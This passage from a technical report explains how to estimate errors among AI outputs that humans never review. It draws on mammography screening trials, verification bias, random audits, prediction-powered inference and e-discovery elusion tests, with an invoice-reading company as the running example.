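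Google DeepMind describes these as "hypothetical medical settings". The clinicians' answers came from existing records, so the test could not show how they would respond to a deferral. In the hospital experiment described earlier, deferral changed some decisions.

A threshold set on stored scans can also be wrong for new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first evaluated a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The researchers found a distribution shift in the new cases and had to recalibrate the threshold.

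### Why the error rates can't be compared directly

A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% in the simulation by Leibig and colleagues but only 43.7% in the NHS study. The readers, women and programmes differed, and so did the definition of a miss. The simulation's German dataset contained only cancers that screening had found, so two radiologists together would score 100% by definition. The NHS study followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found after screening.

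This choice also affects the sensitivity measured for AI. Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on the NHS scans and Vara's software, working alone, had 84.6% in Germany, but the gap doesn't show that Google's system is worse. Google's system found more cancers than the first radiologist to read the same scans, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. No software could have been credited with finding interval cancers in the German test.

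Detection gains depend on what the researchers compared the AI with. MASAI's 29% gain and PRAIM's 17.6% are relative to two radiologists, while the 13.8% gain in AI-STREAM, a Korean study, is relative to one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average gain of 13%, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. It advises against using the figure because the trials addressed different questions.

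Radiologists working without AI also recalled different shares of women, about 2% in the Swedish trial, 4% in the German study and 5% in the Spanish one. A method that lowers recalls in Germany might not lower them much in Sweden.

The overall share of scans a system gets right would hide most of these differences. Screening finds cancer in about six women in 1,000, so a system that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Because cancer is so rare, the tiny error rates among low-risk scans don't transfer to work such as reading invoices, where the model may be wrong on one case in 20.

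In the table, the first result in each pair is for the system with AI.

| System | Scans a person read | Cancers that could count as missed | Main result | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | All; about 92% had one reader instead of two | Interval cancers | 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women | Strongest: randomised, with follow-up |
| PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues) | All, with two readers | None yet; follow-up continues | 6.7 and 5.7 cancers found per 1,000 | Moderate: large and in routine use, but radiologists chose which scans had AI support |
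| PRAIM with normal scans unread | 43% | Those that radiologists found in the normal scans | 16.7% more cancers found than in the control group | Weak: a calculation after the study |
| Spanish study (Allegretto) | About a third under the AI strategy | Those that only the other strategy found | 7.3 and 6.3 cancers found per 1,000 | Moderate: prospective, probably with both strategies applied to the same women |
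| Vara simulation (Leibig and colleagues) | At most 37% | Only those found at screening | Sensitivity of 89.8% and 87.2% | Weak: stored scans and assumed behaviour |
| CoDoC (Google DeepMind) | Workload 66% lower | Those in existing records | 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers | Weak: stored scans and recorded opinions |
| Google system on NHS scans | All | Those diagnosed within 39 months | Sensitivity of 54.1% and 43.7% | Moderate: long follow-up, but the AI did not affect care |

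## How can errors be measured among outputs nobody reviewed?

The invoice company can count the corrections its clerks make, but it learns nothing about errors in the 8,000 invoices a day that they never open. Even if the clerks found all 400 errors in the queue, the model's overall error rate could be anywhere from 4% (if every auto-accepted reading were right) to 84% (if every one were wrong). The high scores make 84% hard to believe, but the company needs separate evidence that the scores are reliable.

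### Labels only where the model had doubts

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a lender whose records showed whether borrowers had repaid, but only for applications its loan officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore test an AI where it would have refused loans the officers approved, but not where it would have approved loans they refused.

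Reweighting the labelled cases, the earlier remedy for a changed mix of invoices, does not help here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such corrections require every case to have had some chance of getting a label. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, an invoice that scores 0.97 has no chance of getting one, so reweighting the queue cannot account for it. The company is better off than the court or the lender, because the invoice is on file and a clerk can read it at any time.

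Medical researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*, which arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

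Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales the cases found in each group up to the group's full size. This gives an estimated 50 × 100/75 = 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 5 × 400/40 = 50 among the normal scans, so the estimated sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The invoice company can't make this correction because it has no equivalent of the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. Its confidence score routed 100% of the errors the company knows about to the clerks, but only 80% of all errors.

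The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one case of disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction also assumes that only the test result affects who gets the examination, and that the data can't show whether this is true. For example, a patient with a normal scan may have a biopsy because a doctor has noticed something else. If the company picks invoices at random, it knows the assumption holds.

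### A lower correction rate with more errors

Suppose an update halves the model's errors on creased photocopies, though the photocopies still get low scores. In the same month, a large supplier adopts the misleading layout described earlier, which puts an old balance beside the amount due.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the queue of 2,000 invoices | 400 | 200 |
| Corrections by the clerks | 300 | 150 |
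| Corrections as a share of the queue | 15% | 7.5% |
| Errors among the 8,000 auto-accepted invoices | 100 | 384 |
| Wrong amounts left after review | 220 | About 456 |

A manager who watched only the correction rate would think the model had improved, and might lower the threshold to save the clerks' time. But the company would be paying twice as many wrong amounts as before. The correction rate can also fall because the clerks miss more errors, for example through the low-prevalence effect.

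### Random audits

Random audits provide evidence about errors in outputs that were not selected for review. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), a study of Norwegian census records, describes a project that reviewed only the images with the lowest confidence or an invalid label. It suggests also checking a random 3% of the high-confidence images. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) similarly recommends showing reviewers some high-confidence items and treating a change in the correction rate for those items as a warning.

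If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all find no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/*n*. So 300 random checks with no errors support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

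The company's true error rate is 1.25%, so 300 checks would find no errors only about 2% of the time. An audit of 800 invoices would find about ten errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.3%. An audit of 3,200 would find about 40, which narrows the interval to between 0.9% and 1.7%.

These intervals assume that the company fixes the number of checks in advance. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough needs a method that stays valid however often someone looks at the results, as the drift tests described earlier do. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) use *confidence sequences* for this in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. They tested their method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. It needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that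 also let the auditor stop at any time.

### When auditors miss errors

Let *c* be the auditors' catch rate and *f* the share of right readings that they wrongly report as errors. The share of audited invoices they report is *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so

*p* = (reported share − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

Suppose the company audits 3,000 auto-accepted invoices, of which about 37 are wrong, and the auditors miss 30% of the errors. They find 26 errors, or 0.87% of the invoices. If they raise no false alarms, dividing by 0.7 gives 1.24%, close to the true rate. But if they also report 1.25% of the right readings as errors, matching the clerks' rate of wrong overrides, they add 37 false alarms and the reported error rate rises to 2.1%. A second check of the 63 reported invoices, like the one suggested earlier for wrong overrides, would remove most of the false alarms.

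Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a sample in which reviewers find no errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* such checks is about 3/(0.7*n*), so 300 checks support only a rate below about 1.4%. The company would need about 430 to support a rate below 1%.

The company can measure the catch rate, *c*, by planting known errors. If auditors find 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about 60% to 79%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected estimate between 1.1% and 1.4%, and chance in which invoices the audit picked would widen the range.

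Planted errors can change the catch rate they are meant to measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical data. The researchers mixed in cases with known answers and gave labellers feedback on them. Abnormal cases made up 20% of the ordinary work. When they made up half of the known-answer cases instead of 20%, the labellers' mistakes were less tilted towards misses. A catch rate measured with many planted errors therefore applies only to audits that also plant many errors.

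A company can also have two auditors check the same invoices independently. Suppose each finds 21 errors, and 15 of these are the same. The first auditor has then found 15 of the second's 21, which suggests that the first catches 71% of errors and that there are about 29 in all. This assumes that errors missed by one auditor are no harder than average for the other to find. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true catch rate is lower.

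Auditors may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how much of the private grant money given to US universities was for research. Three people labeled the same 651 grant descriptions, and all three agreed on only 77% of them. The estimated total differed by $3.93 billion depending on whose labels were used, which was 2.7 times the uncertainty from sampling. Reading more descriptions would not have resolved that difference. The readers had to discuss the 152 descriptions they disagreed on and settle on answers.

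Complaints are a poor replacement for an audit because a supplier who is underpaid will probably write in, but one who is overpaid may not. de Groot and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most who passed only had a follow-up telephone call. When the researchers corrected the results using the 181 patients who passed but were X-rayed anyway, the share of passes that were right fell below the 97% needed to rule out fractures safely.

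### Checking some groups more heavily

An audit can check risky groups at a higher rate, as long as the analysis adjusts for the different rates. Suppose 800 of the auto-accepted invoices come from new suppliers and 7,200 from established ones, and the company checks 200 from each group at random. An invoice from a new supplier has a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each error found in that group represents four, while an invoice from an established supplier has a 1 in 36 chance, so each error found there represents 36.

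| Suppliers | Auto-accepted invoices | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 800 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Established | 7,200 | 200 | 2 | 36 | 72 |

The estimate is 112 errors in 8,000 invoices, or 1.4%. Without the weights, 12 errors in 400 checks would suggest 3%.

Equal samples give the company a useful error rate for new suppliers, but the overall estimate now depends on very few errors. One more error on an established supplier's invoice would raise it from 1.4% to 1.85%. The most precise overall estimate comes from *Neyman allocation*, which divides the checks in proportion to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the size of a group and *p* its error rate. If the true rates are 5% for new suppliers and 0.83% for established ones, they get 84 and 316 checks. The standard error is then only about 7% smaller than with a simple random sample of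 400, so the company gains little unless its groups differ more than these do.

The choice of groups can also reflect how much harm an error does. Lin and colleagues note that mistaking cattle for a lion in the Kenyan records would inflate a biodiversity score, and the payment based on it, more than confusing two common species. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which the experts' corrections lowered to 4.94.

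Koomullil tested a policy that used some of its human labels to learn where the machine labels were likely to be wrong and the rest to target expensive mistakes. With 100 human labels, its typical error was 42% smaller than when the chance of selection depended only on the money involved. The result came from replaying choices on descriptions that people had already read, and it depended on how the policy used its first labels. The policy also had to give every description a minimum chance of selection. If a description with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected and its machine label is wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors. If the sample includes no such description, the estimate will be too low and will look more certain than it is.

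### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model to label many cases and a small human sample to correct the model's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), the estimate is

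λ × (model's average on cases without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on cases with both.

Suppose a second model checks all 8,000 auto-accepted invoices, and people check a random 400 of them. The model flags 3% of the invoices people did not check. In the human sample, it flags ten invoices (2.5%), and people find four errors (1%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 3% + (1% − 2.5%) = 1.5%. This is higher than the 1% people found because their sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged invoices than the rest.

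The method corrects a bad model's bias, but its estimate may be less precise than one from the human labels alone. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets, and *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose it from the data. If a checker flags 60 of the 100 errors along with 180 correct readings, then with λ = 1 the 400 human labels would give only as much precision as about 170 labels without the model. With the best λ, about 0.23, they would give as much as about 460. With a much better checker, which flagged 90 of the 100 errors and only ten correct readings, they would give as much as about 1,700. Because errors are rare, even a modest rate of false flags removes most of the benefit.

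The method needs accurate human labels and a sample chosen with known probabilities from the cases the estimate is meant to describe. The company can't use its clerks' 2,000 daily reviews as that sample, because they come only from the queue.

Koomullil applied a version of the method to 121,070 grant descriptions. Before correction, eight ways of predicting the labels gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Correction with the 651 descriptions that people had read brought the totals within $0.4 billion of one another. But combining the AI readers shortened the confidence interval by only 3%, because their votes had already been used to decide which descriptions people would read. If the company can choose among several checkers with different prices, it could use the method in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), which chooses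 models for each case and divides one budget between model calls and human labels.

### The elusion test in legal search

Parties to a US lawsuit must make a reasonable search for relevant documents, and they often use software to decide which ones lawyers read. *Elusion* is the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the documents the software set aside.

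For example, software selects 100,000 of 600,000 documents, and lawyers find 20,000 relevant ones among them. They then read 2,399 of the other 500,000 and find 24 relevant ones, or 1%. This suggests that about 5,000 relevant documents remain, so the search has found about 80% of the total. Lawyers call that share *recall*, and it corresponds to the share of errors routed to reviewers. Allowing for sampling error, recall could be from about 73% to 86%.

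A search can have low elusion and still have poor recall. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents with the same 1% elusion, the search would have missed five-sixths of all the relevant documents. Likewise, a company with a selective risk of 1% could have sent most of the model's errors to reviewers, or very few.

A sample of 2,399 documents became common because it gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number, which became part of a rule for when to stop reviewing. The 2-point margin applies when about half of the documents are relevant. The actual interval is narrower when elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, is around 1%. A 2-point margin would be useless at that level. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that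 vendors use such margins to make a plain random sample of 2,400 documents sound more meaningful.

When the software arrived around 2010, courts and lawyers wanted assurance that it worked, according to Roitblat (2022) in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*. Any search with less than perfect recall misses relevant documents, which makes it difficult for judges. The parties often negotiate search methods and standards for success, as Roitblat (2021) notes in *FOMO*, so an estimate of what the search missed can help settle whether to continue. Roitblat argues from models and two sets of documents that even a search with moderate recall is unlikely to miss a whole topic, because the documents it finds usually cover the same topics as those it misses. The company can't rely on this overlap, because finding one wrong payment doesn't recover another.

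### Retraining on corrections from the queue

A company that retrains its model only on corrections from the queue may improve its reading of creased photocopies but not of the misleading layout. The effect could be worse if the company also adds the auto-accepted readings to the training data as if someone had confirmed them, because hundreds of old balances would then be labeled as correct answers.

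*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends picking claims at random, with suspicious-looking claims more likely to be picked. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) measured a similar effect in software that decides which calls an AI agent should make. The software normally learned only from the calls it allowed. When the researchers made it try some of the calls it would have skipped, its average AUROC for predicting useful calls rose. The results varied widely between tests and did not include the cost of the extra calls.

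*Improving Classification Performance With Human Feedback* (2024) found that accuracy rose steadily as researchers corrected ten mistakes at a time and retrained the model. But the researchers already had the right answer for every test case, so they could correct confident errors that a review queue would never contain. They also removed the corrected cases from the test set, which raises measured accuracy even if the model learns nothing, because it had got those cases wrong.

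*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested models retrained on a mix of new human labels and labels from earlier versions of the model. Accuracy improved, but bias increased. The human labels in that study came from a random sample of cases, so a company that gets all its human labels from the review queue would start from a worse position.

Credit card companies get some labels from outside the queue, because customers report frauds that nobody investigated. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on these later labels, then combined their predictions. On two real datasets, this produced more precise fraud alerts than a single classifier trained on all the labels. The invoice company could use random audits as its outside source, but it should keep some audited invoices out of training to test the new model.

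### Dividing a budget between the queue and the audit

Reading a random auto-accepted invoice takes as long as reading one in the queue but corrects far fewer errors. If clerks catch 75% of errors, they make about 15 corrections per 100 invoices in the queue and about one per 100 auto-accepted invoices. However, an audit only has to replace the least useful reviews, those of the highest-scoring invoices in the queue.

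Suppose 5% of the 100 highest-scoring invoices in the queue are wrong. If the company accepts these unread and audits 100 random invoices instead, it loses about four corrections a day and gains one. This leaves three more wrong amounts a day, or 0.03% of all invoices. After 30 days, the company has 3,000 random checks, enough to narrow a 1.25% error rate to a range of about 0.9% to 1.7%, if the auditors catch every error.

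The audit would also reveal the change in the supplier's layout. Auditors who miss 30% of errors would find about six a week before the change and 24 a week after it. With only ten checks a day, the company would need ten weeks to see the same difference. The number of checks needed for a given precision barely depends on the total number of invoices, so auditing takes a smaller share of a large company's budget.

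How much auditing is worthwhile also depends on the harm an error does. Lijo considers a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is this low, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

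*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to continuously adjust the confidence threshold that determines which outputs get reviewed. People review everything below the threshold and spot-check a small random share γ of the outputs above it. The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable share of the model's errors that nobody reviews. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by ηα, where η is a small step size, and each error found by a spot check raises it by η(1 − γ − α)/γ. With γ = 5% and α = 20%, one error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 15η, enough to offset 75 errors found below it, because each error found by a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold.

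They prove that the share of errors nobody reviews stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/*n* of α on average, where *n* is the expected number of errors the model has made. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor or the cases change, but it can take a long time to become useful. With η = 0.001, the invoice model would have to make 51,000 errors, about 100 days' worth, before the guarantee came within 2 percentage points of the target. In tests on AI safety judgments, text labels and images, the method and two refinements mostly came close to their targets, though the refinements slightly exceeded theirs on one set of safety judgments.

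The proof assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. If they miss more in the spot checks than in the queue, as the low-prevalence effect suggests, the threshold will settle too low and more errors than intended will go unreviewed.
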